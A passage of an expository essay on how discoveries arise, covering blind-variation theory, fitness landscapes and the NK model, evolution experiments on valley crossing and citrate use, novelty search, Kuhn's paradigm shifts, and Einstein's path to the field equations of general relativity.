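Gabora's objections are harder to answer. The judges decided what counted as progress, and Picasso may have cared about something else. A sketch he didn't use may also have helped him develop his ideas. Drawing the mother on the ladder could have shown him what effect the dead child would have, just as Watson and Crick's failed model gave them something to test. Gabora adds that successive drafts of a novel or a machine probably converge more clearly than these sketches do. Simonton himself expects blind variation to matter more in the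 arts than in the physical sciences, where researchers agree more on what counts as a solution.

Even if Picasso's sketches did wander, each may have been fairly likely. Suppose an artist sees five promising ways to draw a figure and tries them in random order. Her sketches will show no steady progress, but each of the five had a 20% chance of being tried first. The order of Picasso's sketches is evidence about how well he could predict which would work, but it doesn't show how surprising any one sketch was.

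### Whether expertise guides the variations

Many critics think creative people know too much for their ideas to count as blind. The psychologist Robert Sternberg argued in 1998 that experts direct their search, and a year later he compared the theory to "conventional religious faith". Subrata Dasgupta made a related argument in 2004, concluding that a Darwinian process didn't explain three episodes from the careers of the engineer James Watt, the scientist Jagadish Chandra Bose, and Picasso.

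Simonton replied that Dasgupta had attacked a version of the theory that no modern supporter held and applied the wrong test to it. By 2022 Simonton had given up the Darwinian label, and he blamed his own changes to Campbell's theory for much of the criticism.

In Gabora's alternative account, human memory stores things by their features, so one memory can call up another that shares some of them, even if the person has never noticed the connection. A creative person can therefore produce a few ideas that are much better than chance, without needing many blind ones. Gabora argues that the more knowledge shapes ideas in this way, the more their improvement is due to knowledge rather than selection.

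She also doubts that selection can work on ideas. Two animals are variants if they share an ancestor, and biologists can measure how closely they are related. But any idea can combine with any other, so nobody can say which ideas are variants of a given one. Selection also needs competing variants to face the same standards, but each attempt changes the standards by which the person judges the next.

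This last point bears on Campbell's requirement of a consistent selection process, but how much it matters depends on the task. Picasso could change his mind about what the painting should be, whereas Krebs measured urea the same way for every substance and so could compare the hundredth result with the first. A scientist who redefines the problem halfway through is more like Picasso.

Simonton's main reply is that sightedness comes in degrees. The fairly obvious idea in the table scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness, so it is partly guided and partly blind. He also accepts that experts rule out many ideas they know won't work. For example, no modern chemist would try to explain a reaction with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. But he claims that expertise runs out at some point, and that anyone who goes further has to make mistakes.

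That reply concedes most of the critics' points about expertise. The remaining disagreement is about how much knowledge contributes to a given discovery, which neither the formula nor the *Guernica* study measures.

### Discarded ideas or knowledge

Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible solutions, one of which is right, and a researcher has no idea which. A correct first guess would have a surprisal of about 10 bits. She can test the solutions one by one, which takes about 500 tries on average, or she can use what she knows to rule some out first.

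| Solutions left after using her knowledge | Bits that knowledge supplies | Bits left for trial and error | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | about 500 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 6.6 | about 50 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The solution is equally improbable in every row. In the first row, the researcher finds it entirely by trying ideas and discarding the failures, and in the last, entirely through knowledge. Linus Pauling recommended the first approach when he advised a student to "have lots of ideas and throw away the bad ones". Gabora's account of memory is closer to the lower rows. A researcher with the knowledge in the last row is certain to take the right step, even if it looks inspired to everyone else.

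The discovery of base pairing in DNA is an intermediate case. According to Simonton, Watson knew that one of four possible arrangements would fit inside the double helix, so each had about a 25% chance. If Watson had used Chargaff's finding, he would have had much less to try. But he was relying on incorrect textbook structures, which led him away from the right answer until Donohue corrected them. Knowledge reduces the number of tries only if it is correct. An expert who has wrongly ruled out the solution can try every remaining option without finding it.

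*The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Campbell in holding that the knowledge that guides a search today came from earlier trial and error, whose successes people remembered. On this view, a guided step takes few attempts only because people have already made and discarded many others. The claim is hard to test when it covers all knowledge, since most of the earlier trials left no record. *The trial-and-error method* cautions that the success of the theory of biological evolution shows that blind variation is sufficient, but not that it is necessary, and the same caution applies to creative thought.

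In some cases, such as the Wright brothers' wind-tunnel tests, the earlier trial and error is easy to see. The brothers were likely to choose a good wing for their later aircraft because they had already tested small models and discarded the bad ones. They and anyone else who had the measurements could use them again for the next aircraft.

How much a person loses when an idea fails depends on where they test it. Someone who rejects an idea in thought loses almost nothing, and someone who tests a model wing in a wind tunnel loses a little time. Testing a full-size glider can be fatal, as it was for Otto Lilienthal, who crashed one of his in 1896.

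## Advances that need several changes at once

Trial and error works best when each change succeeds or fails on its own, but sometimes each change does harm by itself and only the combination helps. A more powerful engine makes a car with weak brakes dangerous, and stronger brakes add useless weight to a car with a small engine. An engineer who tests the two changes separately will reject both, although together they would make a better car.

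Engineers can manage a long chain of steps because they get feedback along the way. If an advance needs several changes at once, they see no improvement until they have found the whole combination.

### Fitness landscapes and the NK model

Biologists study coupled changes using a *fitness landscape*, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. It gives every possible design a fitness, or measure of success, and treats two designs as neighbours if they differ by one change. In biology the designs are usually versions of a gene, and fitness measures how fast the organisms carrying them multiply. A *peak* is a design that is fitter than all its neighbours. A *rugged landscape* has many peaks, with less fit designs between them.

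On a fitness landscape, natural selection moves a species towards fitter neighbouring genotypes, so the species tends to stop at the first peak it reaches. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) recounts Wright's worry that this would leave a species on a low peak while innumerable others were higher. The paper calls the landscape very useful, but an enormous oversimplification because it leaves out everything that happens between an organism's genes and its success.

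Stuart Kauffman's *NK model* shows how interactions create peaks. A design has N parts, and the contribution of each part depends on its own version and on the versions of K other parts. The fitness of the design is the average contribution:

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Kauffman drew the contributions at random, but this example uses chosen values because they are easier to follow. It has three parts, each in an old version (0) or a new one (1). With K = 0, an old part contributes 0.6 and a new part 0.9, whatever the other parts are. With K = 1, part 1 depends on part 2, part 2 on part 3, and part 3 on part 1. A part then contributes 0.6 if it and the part it depends on are both old, 0.9 if both are new, and 0.3 if one is old and the other new.

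| Design | f₁ (K = 1) | f₂ (K = 1) | f₃ (K = 1) | Fitness (K = 1) | Fitness (K = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each of the four designs left out of the table has the same fitness as the listed design with the same number of new parts. With K = 0, every new part helps, so single improvements lead from 000 to 111 in any order. With K = 1, 000 is a peak, so someone who accepts only improvements will never leave it. But if she makes one bad change anyway, all three possible next changes are improvements, and two of them lead to 111 without another loss.

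A higher K usually means more peaks. When every part depends on all the others, changing one part redraws every part's contribution, so a design's fitness gives no information about its neighbours' fitness. With 20 parts in two versions each, a design has 20 neighbours and a 1 in 21 chance of being fitter than all of them, so about 50,000 of the million or so designs are peaks. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, simulated walks that moved to a random fitter neighbour until they reached a peak. On landscapes with nine sites and four options per site, the share of walks that ended on one of the highest 14% of peaks fell from 100% to 25% as K rose from 0 to 8.

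### How a population crosses a valley

A population can cross a fitness valley even though selection opposes the first step. In the standard example, which *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* traces to Motoo Kimura, two mutations are each harmful alone but harmless together. This can happen when two letters of an RNA molecule bind to each other. Changing one breaks the bond, and changing the other to match restores it. In other cases the pair is beneficial. Such double mutations occur in cancers and microbes and have driven waves of pandemics, according to *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*.

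In a small population, a harmful mutation may spread by luck to the whole population, and a second mutation can follow later. Such a spread is extremely unlikely in a large population, where the second mutation instead arises in one of the few individuals that carry the first. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* calls this process stochastic tunnelling.

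Yoh Iwasa, Franziska Michor and Martin Nowak calculated the rate of tunnelling in 2004, and Daniel Weissman and colleagues extended the theory in 2009. A rough version of the argument uses five quantities: the number of cells n, the rates u₁ and u₂ of the first and second mutations, the reduction in fitness δ from the first mutation alone, and the chance w that a double mutant takes over once it appears.

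If the first mutation is neutral, the line of cells descended from one mutant lasts t generations with a probability of about 1/t. A line that lasts that long has usually grown to about t cells, so it has included about t² cells in all. Each of them has a chance u₂w of founding a successful line of double mutants. Success becomes likely when t² reaches about 1/(u₂w), and a line survives that long with a probability of about √(u₂w). Since nu₁ new mutants appear in each generation,

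rate of crossing with a neutral first step ≈ n × u₁ × √(u₂w).

If the first mutation is harmful, selection removes the line after it has included about 1/δ cells on average. The chance of success is then about u₂w/δ, which gives

rate of crossing with a harmful first step ≈ n × u₁ × u₂w/δ.

The formula for the harmful case applies when δ is much larger than √(u₂w). The table uses a million cells, a rate of one in ten million for each mutation, and a 10% chance that a double mutant takes over.

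| Effect of the first mutation alone | Chance that one mutant's line succeeds | Average wait, in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% harmful | 1 in a million | 10 million |
| 10% harmful | 1 in 10 million | 100 million |
| Fatal | 1 in 100 million | 1 billion |

If the first mutation gave a 1% advantage, it would become established after about 1,000 generations, and the second would do so about 100 generations after the first had spread. Changing the intermediate step from slightly helpful to slightly harmful therefore makes the wait thousands of times longer. A larger population shortens the wait proportionally, because more cells carry the first mutation at any time.

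Luck can also make a harmful step easier to survive. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* simulates genetically identical individuals whose fitness differs by chance. When these differences last, they help the population get past the harmful step, because an individual that was already unusually fit can carry a harmful mutation and still compete.

### Five mutations in 120 orders

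Experiments can test how often evolution faces such valleys. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for an enzyme that destroys antibiotics. With all five mutations, it takes 4,100 micrograms per millilitre of the antibiotic cefotaxime to stop the bacteria, up from 0.088 with none. The team built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured the resistance of each.

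Five mutations can accumulate in 120 orders. In 102 of these, at least one step fails to increase resistance, so selection for resistance would not favour it. The mutation M182T, for instance, has no clear effect on resistance when added to the original gene. G238S alone raises resistance to 1.4, and the two together raise it to 32. G238S speeds up the destruction of the drug but makes the enzyme less stable, and M182T then helps by restoring the stability.

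Interactions between the mutations ruled out most of the orders, but they did not create a valley. Each of the other 31 combinations has at least one single change that improves it, so the landscape has only one peak and selection cannot get stuck. If every helpful mutation is equally likely to come next, the most likely order has a probability of one in six, because two mutations help at the start, three help after G238S, and only one helps at each later step. The surprisal of that order is therefore only 2.6 bits, even though there are 120 possible orders.

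Weinreich and colleagues chose these mutations because they were known to work well together, so the experiment doesn't show how likely evolution was to find this combination among all possible ones. They also counted only direct routes. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, considers a count that includes routes in which mutations are gained and lost. There are then about 18 billion possible routes, of which only 27 increase resistance at every step. He found that many more become available if steps with no effect on resistance are also allowed.

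### A rugged landscape that evolution can climb

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) mapped a much larger set of designs. They made almost all of the 262,144 possible versions of a nine-letter stretch of DNA in a gene that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to survive. They then grew the bacteria with the antibiotic trimethoprim and sequenced their DNA to see which versions became more common.

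About 93% of the versions did not work. After leaving out non-working versions with no working neighbour, the team analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 versions with 514 peaks, only 74 of them high. The team then simulated a million uphill walks from random starting points, and 76.5% still reached a high peak, in fewer than six steps on average.

The high peaks were easy to reach because so many routes led to them. Nine steps from a high peak, only about 1% of the shortest routes rose at every step, but the number of routes grows so fast with distance that the average version still had about 1,200 rising ones, compared with only about two to low peaks. Walks from the same starting point typically ended on about 30 different high peaks. A walk was therefore likely to reach some high peak, even though its chance of reaching a particular one could be small.

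Li and Zhang tested whether this result was general. In six measured landscapes, including this one, the share of walks that reached one of the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97%. They also found an error in the comparison that had made this landscape seem about as rugged as possible. The landscape has only 9% as many peaks as it would if the fitness values were shuffled at random, or 35% if only the values of working versions were shuffled. Some rugged landscapes are easy to climb, but they can't be identified from the number of peaks alone.

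### The bacteria that learned to use citrate

Earlier improvements can also enable or block later ones. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory and its successors have kept 12 populations of *E. coli* growing on a little glucose, in a medium that contains about 12 times as much citrate. Ordinary *E. coli* cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved a weak ability to use it, and by 33,000 generations some of that population's cells could use all the citrate in the medium.

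The first mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a citrate transporter gene next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. A later mutation activated a second transporter. A strain with just these two changes can use citrate fully, according to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, but this ability apparently could not evolve through these two changes without earlier mutations.

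Researchers tested this by reviving frozen bacteria from different times and letting them evolve again. Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* reports that they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users more often. At least one mutation in the first 20,000 generations had apparently made citrate use more likely to evolve.

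Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, then added the first citrate mutation directly to older strains, including the ancestor. In the ancestor it seemed to give an advantage of about 1%, although that was close to the smallest difference they could measure. In 11 of 23 later strains it was harmful, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%. The mutation had probably been slightly useful from the beginning, but other mutations were more useful and outcompeted it. Some of them then made it harmful, and it became useful again only after further mutations. A search that always takes the largest immediate gain can therefore make another useful step harmful until further changes are made.

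The long wait also depended on how the laboratory fed the bacteria. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, gave bacteria citrate with little or no other food. In most of their experiments they moved the bacteria to fresh medium weekly, whereas Lenski's laboratory does so daily. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains, some in as few as 12 generations. Six of the 12 flasks started from Lenski's ancestral strain produced citrate users within nine weeks, though these grew weakly.

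They concluded that the rarity was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. Minnich and Hovde (2025) point out in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no other population in his experiment has evolved the ability in another 20 years. Both results make sense if the value of the first step depends on the conditions. Weak citrate use gives a cell an advantage of about 1% when it gets fresh glucose every day, but may determine whether the cell can grow at all when the glucose has been gone for most of a week.

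### Interdependent parts in inventions

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson applied the NK model to technology in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001). They studied more than 17,000 US patents from 1990 and treated the technical subclasses that patent examiners assign to each invention as its parts. They estimated how strongly the parts interact from how easily inventors had combined each one with others before. If 100 earlier patents in a subclass combined it with 80 other subclasses, it probably fits with many things, whereas if they combined it with only ten, it may work only in particular arrangements.

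Fleming and Sorenson used later citations to measure an invention's usefulness. Citations were highest for inventions with moderately interdependent parts and lower for those with highly interdependent ones. This roughly matches the NK model, in which some interaction creates higher peaks but too much makes them hard to find. In a later study, they found that drawing on published science helped most when the parts were highly interdependent. Scientific knowledge may help inventors choose which combinations to try, or give them a reason to continue after early failures.

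However, the study measures interdependence only indirectly. A part may have been combined with few others because it fits with few, or because nobody has had a reason to try more. Patents also leave out most failed combinations, so the study cannot show how many attempts the successful ones took.

### When the goal misleads

A searcher can also get stuck because her measure of progress is wrong. If she keeps only designs that resemble the goal, she will discard useful intermediate designs that don't resemble it. Researchers in evolutionary computing, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, call this *deception*. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) argues that deception is typical of real problems, because the larger and more complex a problem is, the less likely it is to have a measure of progress that leads directly to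 the goal.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed *novelty search* as a remedy. It ignores the goal and rewards designs that behave differently from earlier ones. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved controllers for simulated robots in mazes. When they rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, the robots tended to get stuck in dead ends near it, and only 3 of 40 runs in the harder maze succeeded. When they rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs in that maze succeeded. Moving away from the exit reduced the reward for closeness but could increase the reward for novelty.

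The maze suits this method because a robot can finish in a limited number of places. If the search distinguishes 20 positions in each of two directions, there are only 400 endpoints, and reaching new ones will eventually lead to the exit. If a behaviour had ten such dimensions, there would be about ten trillion possible outcomes, and novelty alone would be a poor guide unless something else limited the search.

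Stanley had the idea for novelty search while using Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. A user picks one or more images, the program makes altered copies, and the user picks again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Stanley was breeding an image that resembled an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. A few more choices turned the image into a car. Someone who wanted a car from the start would have had little reason to keep an alien face.

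The alien face was a good stepping stone to a car, but that doesn't mean a car was likely. Stanley would have been pleased with a teapot or a bird too, and the chance of finding some recognisable picture is much higher than the chance of finding a car. Brian Woolley and Stanley later had a program try to reproduce pictures that Picbreeder users had found, rewarding it for resemblance, but it failed with the more complex ones. This suggests that the users' steps were easy only because nobody was aiming for a particular picture.

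A scientist who needs a cure for a particular disease cannot be so flexible. One compromise is to let the program search for variety and let people choose what to pursue. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) tries this in deceptive mazes, on the grounds that people are good at recognising a promising intermediate step even when they don't know where it will lead. Some AI systems that evolve computer programs also keep varied candidates, including ones that are not currently the best.

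### Ways round a valley

A step that makes things worse can still be unsurprising. For example, a mechanic who takes a working engine apart leaves the car unusable for the afternoon. People who accept only immediate gains can't cross a valley, a stretch where results get worse before they improve. Someone who knows why the loss will be temporary may cross it by ordinary steps. Without that knowledge, the chance of getting past the valley depends on what other routes are available.

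In neutral drift, a searcher makes changes that neither help nor harm until an improvement comes within reach, so no step has to be improbable. *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) explains that protein engineers have long known they may need several sideways or downhill steps before an uphill one becomes possible. This takes time because sideways steps give no feedback about direction. Li and Zhang note that real landscapes have far more sites than the measured ones. Peaks that seem isolated in a small landscape often become reachable in a very large one, where the main difficulty may be finding a better design among many equally good ones.

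Modular design reduces the number of interactions between parts, which corresponds to a lower K in the NK model. The Wright brothers took this approach when they worked on control, lift and thrust separately. The steps within each module can then be ordinary, although it may take an unusual step to choose the modules.

A change of goal can make the first step worthwhile. Feeding bacteria mainly on citrate required no unusual mutation, and it was an obvious choice for researchers who already wanted bacteria that could use citrate. Someone who did not know that citrate use was possible would have been much less likely to try it.

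Jumping over the valley in one larger move usually does require a low-probability choice. If a designer proposes each of two changes in 1 of 100 attempts, and the choices are independent, she proposes both together in 1 of 10,000. The odds are much better if the changes come as a unit that already works. The first citrate mutation changed a long stretch of DNA in one event, but it only copied an existing gene to a place beside an existing switch. Similarly, taking a matching engine and brakes from another car may be the first idea an engineer has.

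Simulated failures use few resources, so a searcher can make 10,000 attempts to find an improbable pair of changes. Simulation can also help her avoid the valley, where intermediate versions work worse than the starting point. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* compares routes between two related antibiotic-destroying enzymes that differ at 163 positions. When a program made the changes in random order, a protein language model gave the intermediate versions much lower plausibility scores than either enzyme. When the program used the scores to choose each change, it found routes on which every intermediate scored about as high as the two enzymes. These scores are predictions, not laboratory measurements, and the program was given both enzymes in advance, whereas someone trying to make a discovery knows only the starting point.

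## New concepts and paradigm shifts

A fitness landscape contains every possible design from the start, but a scientific solution may depend on concepts that don't exist yet. No physicist in 1700 could have proposed that gravity is a curvature of space and time, because mathematicians had not yet developed the geometry needed to describe it.

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, focused on paradigm shifts in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The book contains the best-known argument that the greatest discoveries don't decompose into ordinary steps.

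### Kuhn's account of revolutions

In Kuhn's view, most research is *normal science*, in which scientists solve puzzles under a shared *paradigm*. A paradigm, in the narrow sense, is an achievement that scientists use as a model for further work, such as Newton's *Principia*; the wider sense also includes the theories, methods and values they share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists solving these puzzles expect a reasonable chance of success with familiar methods. Normal science therefore consists largely of probable steps. For example, the result of Charles Coulomb's measurement of the force between electric charges surprised nobody, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it.

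Kuhn called results that don't fit the paradigm *anomalies*. Scientists usually ignore them or explain them away. If especially troublesome anomalies accumulate, they may lose confidence in the paradigm, and the field enters a *crisis*. Scientists then consider rival paradigms, but Kuhn held that no rule determines which one they should choose.

In "The Nature and Necessity of Scientific Revolutions", a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argues that a new paradigm changes the meaning of familiar words. His main example is the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. Many physicists regard Newton's laws as a special case of Einstein's at low speeds. For a body moving at 30 kilometres per second, the Earth's speed around the sun, the two theories' values for momentum differ by only about five parts in a billion. But in Newton's theory the total mass never changes,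 whereas in Einstein's, mass can turn into energy. Kuhn therefore thought that the low-speed equations only look like Newton's, and that nobody could have reinterpreted Newton's symbols in Einstein's terms before Einstein.

A paradigm also determines which problems scientists consider important and which solutions they accept, so each side in a dispute defends its paradigm by that paradigm's own standards. If Kuhn was right, theories, concepts and standards depend on one another as the parts of a design do on a rugged landscape. A new theory may look poor by the old standards, and scientists have little reason to adopt new standards before they accept the theory.

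### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

Probability theory has a similar difficulty with new ideas. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after someone learns the evidence E:

P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E).

No evidence can raise the probability of a theory T if its prior probability, P(T), is zero, and a theory that nobody can state yet has no prior probability at all. The probability of the evidence, P(E), is also uncertain, because it depends partly on how well theories that nobody has thought of would predict that evidence.

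One remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody has proposed. When someone proposes a new theory, its probability comes from the catch-all, and the older theories keep their relative probabilities. In the example below, an experimental result has a 1% chance under each of the older theories, A and B, and a 90% chance under the new theory, C. The last column compares only the proposed theories, because nobody can calculate how well the catch-all predicts the result.

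| Theory | Before anyone proposes C | After someone proposes C | After the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 17% |
| C | Not yet stated | 1% | 50% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 9% | Left out |

The 1% assigned to C is largely a matter of judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether a catch-all like C makes sense. Another problem arises when the result came before the theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts before Einstein explained the difference in 1915. The philosopher Sprenger points out that Bayesians have trouble with such cases because they define confirmation as a rise in probability. If scientists are already certain of the evidence, it can't raise the theory's probability.

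These difficulties concern how much to believe a theory, but the question about breakthroughs is how likely someone is to produce it. A ten-year-old who has never heard of logarithms can't have an opinion about a theorem that uses them, but she may have a good chance of proving it at 18. She will have learned the missing concept by then, through steps she could understand when she reached them.

A system that chooses from a fixed list of hypotheses can't propose one that isn't on the list, but a system that writes text can define new terms using old ones, as people do. Such a system is more likely to reach a new concept if a series of intermediate ideas leads there, each of which it can understand and has some reason to pursue.

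### Changing concepts piece by piece

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1984 that Kuhn had made revolutions look more abrupt than they were. Scientists have theories, methods and aims, and Laudan thought they could change one of these while using the other two to judge the change. In the eighteenth century, for instance, many natural philosophers believed they should infer theories only from what they observed. Theories about invisible fluids and ethers broke this rule but explained a good deal. Scientists gradually came to accept the method of proposing a hypothesis and testing its consequences, partly because these theories had been successful.

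Scientists can reach a revolution much more easily if they can judge and keep each change separately than if the new theory, method and aim are useful only together. Laudan's examples suggest that a mix of old and new parts can work. But they mostly concern how a community comes to accept new standards, often over decades, and don't show how likely anyone was to think of the new theory.

Paul Thagard and Nancy Nersessian studied how new concepts arise. Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, ranked conceptual changes by size, from learning a new example of a familiar concept to reorganising a whole classification. Copernicus made one of the larger changes when he classified the Earth as a planet. People can also form new concepts by combining old ones, as when they applied the idea of a wave to sound. To explain why scientists adopt a new system of concepts, Thagard wrote a computer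 program that compared rival sets of hypotheses by how well the hypotheses in each set explained the evidence and fitted together. The program rated Lavoisier's oxygen theory above the phlogiston theory, which suggests that scientists on both sides of a revolution can share reasons for choosing a theory.

Nersessian found that scientists often create concepts using analogies, mental pictures, thought experiments and limiting cases. Galileo used a limiting case when he considered how bodies fall through thinner and thinner substances. The differences in their speeds shrink, so in a vacuum all bodies should fall at the same speed. James Clerk Maxwell developed his theory of electromagnetism by picturing a magnetic field as a collection of vortices. Neighbouring vortices turning the same way would rub against each other, so he put small wheels between them, as an engineer might in a machine.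 The movement of these wheels came to represent electric current. Maxwell later kept the equations without the mechanical model.

Adding the wheels was an ordinary repair for someone who knew about gears, as Maxwell did, even though it contributed to a theory that physicists now state without a mechanical model. But historians mostly study the analogies that worked, so Maxwell's success doesn't show how probable his path was.

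### Einstein's route to the field equations

Einstein's general theory of relativity is a good test case because many of his working papers survive. In one of them, the Zurich notebook, he recorded his search for the theory's central equations in the winter of 1912–13. The historians Michel Janssen, Jürgen Renn, John Norton and others have gone through its calculations line by line. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) notes that Einstein wrote down equations without explaining them. Historians therefore have to partly guess at his reasons.

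Einstein's search for a new theory of gravity began with a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and his own 1905 special theory of relativity, which allows nothing to travel faster than light. Norton (2020) recounts in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that Einstein first tried to fit gravity into special relativity directly. In the resulting theory, a body's rate of fall depended on its horizontal speed, which contradicted Galileo's finding that all bodies fall alike.

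In 1907 Einstein realized that someone falling from a roof doesn't feel his own weight. This led to his *equivalence principle*, which treats the effects of gravity and acceleration as the same. He could now study gravity by working out what happens in an accelerating laboratory, and by 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, but it violated the conservation of momentum. He fixed this by adding a term to the theory's equation, but the equivalence principle then held only for very small regions.

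By late summer 1912, he had decided to represent gravity by the *metric*, a set of ten quantities at each point that determine distances in space and time:

ds² = Σ g_μν dx_μ dx_ν.

This generalises Pythagoras's theorem. The left side is the squared interval between two nearby points, calculated from the differences in their four coordinates using the numbers g_μν. Einstein still needed *field equations*, which determine the metric from the matter present. He wanted them to agree with Newton's theory for weak gravity and to conserve energy and momentum. He also wanted *general covariance*, meaning that the equations keep the same form in all coordinate systems, because he mistakenly thought this would make all motion relative.

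Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to the Riemann tensor, an array of quantities that describes curvature. The smaller Ricci tensor, which is derived from it, forms one side of the final field equations. The table lists the main equations Einstein considered.

| Date | What Einstein tried | Why he gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 1912–13 | The Ricci tensor | It conflicted with his expectations about weak, unchanging fields |
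| Winter 1912–13 | The same with an extra term, for weak fields | It implied that space near a mass is curved, which he thought was wrong |
| Winter 1912–13 | Part of the Ricci tensor, now called the November tensor | Historians disagree |
| 1913 to October 1915 | The *Entwurf* ("outline") equations, which he built without the Riemann tensor | They failed for rotation, and his argument that they were the only possible choice was wrong |
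| November 4, 1915 | The November tensor again | It excluded the most convenient coordinates for ordinary matter |
| November 11, 1915 | The Ricci tensor, assuming that all matter is electromagnetic | He found that he didn't need this assumption |
| November 25, 1915 | The Ricci tensor with the extra term | He kept it |

Einstein therefore had the correct equations for weak fields almost three years before he published them. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, judges that he missed the final theory by a hair's breadth. The final equations are

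Ricci tensor = −κ(T_μν − ½ g_μν T),

where T_μν describes the energy, momentum and stresses of matter, T is a single number calculated from it, and κ is a constant. The extra term is the one containing T.

Norton (2005), in *What Was Einstein's "Fateful Prejudice"?*, explains why Einstein rejected that term in 1912–13. In an accelerating laboratory, space stays flat and only the time component of the metric varies. Einstein assumed that all unchanging gravitational fields were like this. The assumption was a natural generalisation from the only case he could calculate, but it was wrong, and using it as a check led him to reject a correct step.

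### The rejected equations and the false theory

Historians disagree about why Einstein rejected the November tensor. To compare field equations with Newton's theory, a physicist has to choose suitable coordinates. Today physicists make this choice for convenience and can change it from one problem to the next. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, argue that Einstein treated the choice as a permanent part of his theory. A single coordinate condition then had to recover Newton's theory, conserve energy and momentum, and allow rotating coordinates. The condition he used for the November tensor did not allow rotating coordinates.

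Norton thinks Einstein understood the modern approach but wrongly treated coordinate systems as physically real. He also suggests Einstein got stuck on the long calculation needed to check conservation. Janssen and Renn say their account of Einstein's return to these equations fits either view, which they take as a sign of how hard it is to decide.

Until then, Einstein had started from promising mathematics and tested whether it made physical sense. Now he started from the term he needed to match Newton's theory and added others until energy and momentum were conserved, as he had done to repair his theory in 1912. This produced the *Entwurf* theory, which he and Grossmann published in 1913. That August he devised the "hole argument", which seemed to prove that generally covariant equations couldn't determine the metric in a region without matter.

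The *Entwurf* theory was useful even though its field equations were wrong. In 1914 Einstein developed a general way to derive field equations from one expression, the Lagrangian, and to check that they conserved energy and momentum. He thought this method singled out the *Entwurf* equations. His friend Michele Besso had already warned him that they failed for rotation, but he didn't accept this until September 1915. In October he discovered that his argument for their uniqueness was also wrong. He could now use the same method with other Lagrangians.

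Janssen and Renn believe that he changed one definition. In the *Entwurf* theory, the gravitational field was essentially a single rate of change of the metric. In the new theory it was a combination of three, called a Christoffel symbol. Apart from overall signs, the two definitions are:

- old: ½ g^βτ (∂_ν g_τα)
- new: ½ g^βτ (∂_ν g_τα + ∂_α g_τν − ∂_τ g_αν)

Here ∂_ν g_τα is the rate at which one component of the metric changes along coordinate ν, g^βτ is the inverse of the metric, and the repeated τ means summing over all four coordinates. When Einstein put the new definition into the old Lagrangian and restricted the coordinates slightly, he got the equations with the November tensor that he had rejected in 1912–13. He called the old definition "a fateful prejudice" and the new one "the key" to the solution.

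Other historians, including Norton, have held that Einstein returned to the Riemann tensor first and found the new Lagrangian afterwards. Einstein's later statements support this view. Janssen and Renn reply that he forgot the physical route once he had a simpler mathematical argument to present, and they describe their case as strong but largely circumstantial. In a later article in Physics Today (2015), they concede that there is no conclusive evidence of which came first.

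### Whether the leap disappears

On either account, the last stage needed no great leap. Christoffel symbols were standard mathematics and already appeared in Einstein's equation for falling bodies. Janssen and Renn think substituting them may have been one of the first things he tried. He also knew immediately that he was on the right path, because the physical and mathematical approaches now gave the same equations.

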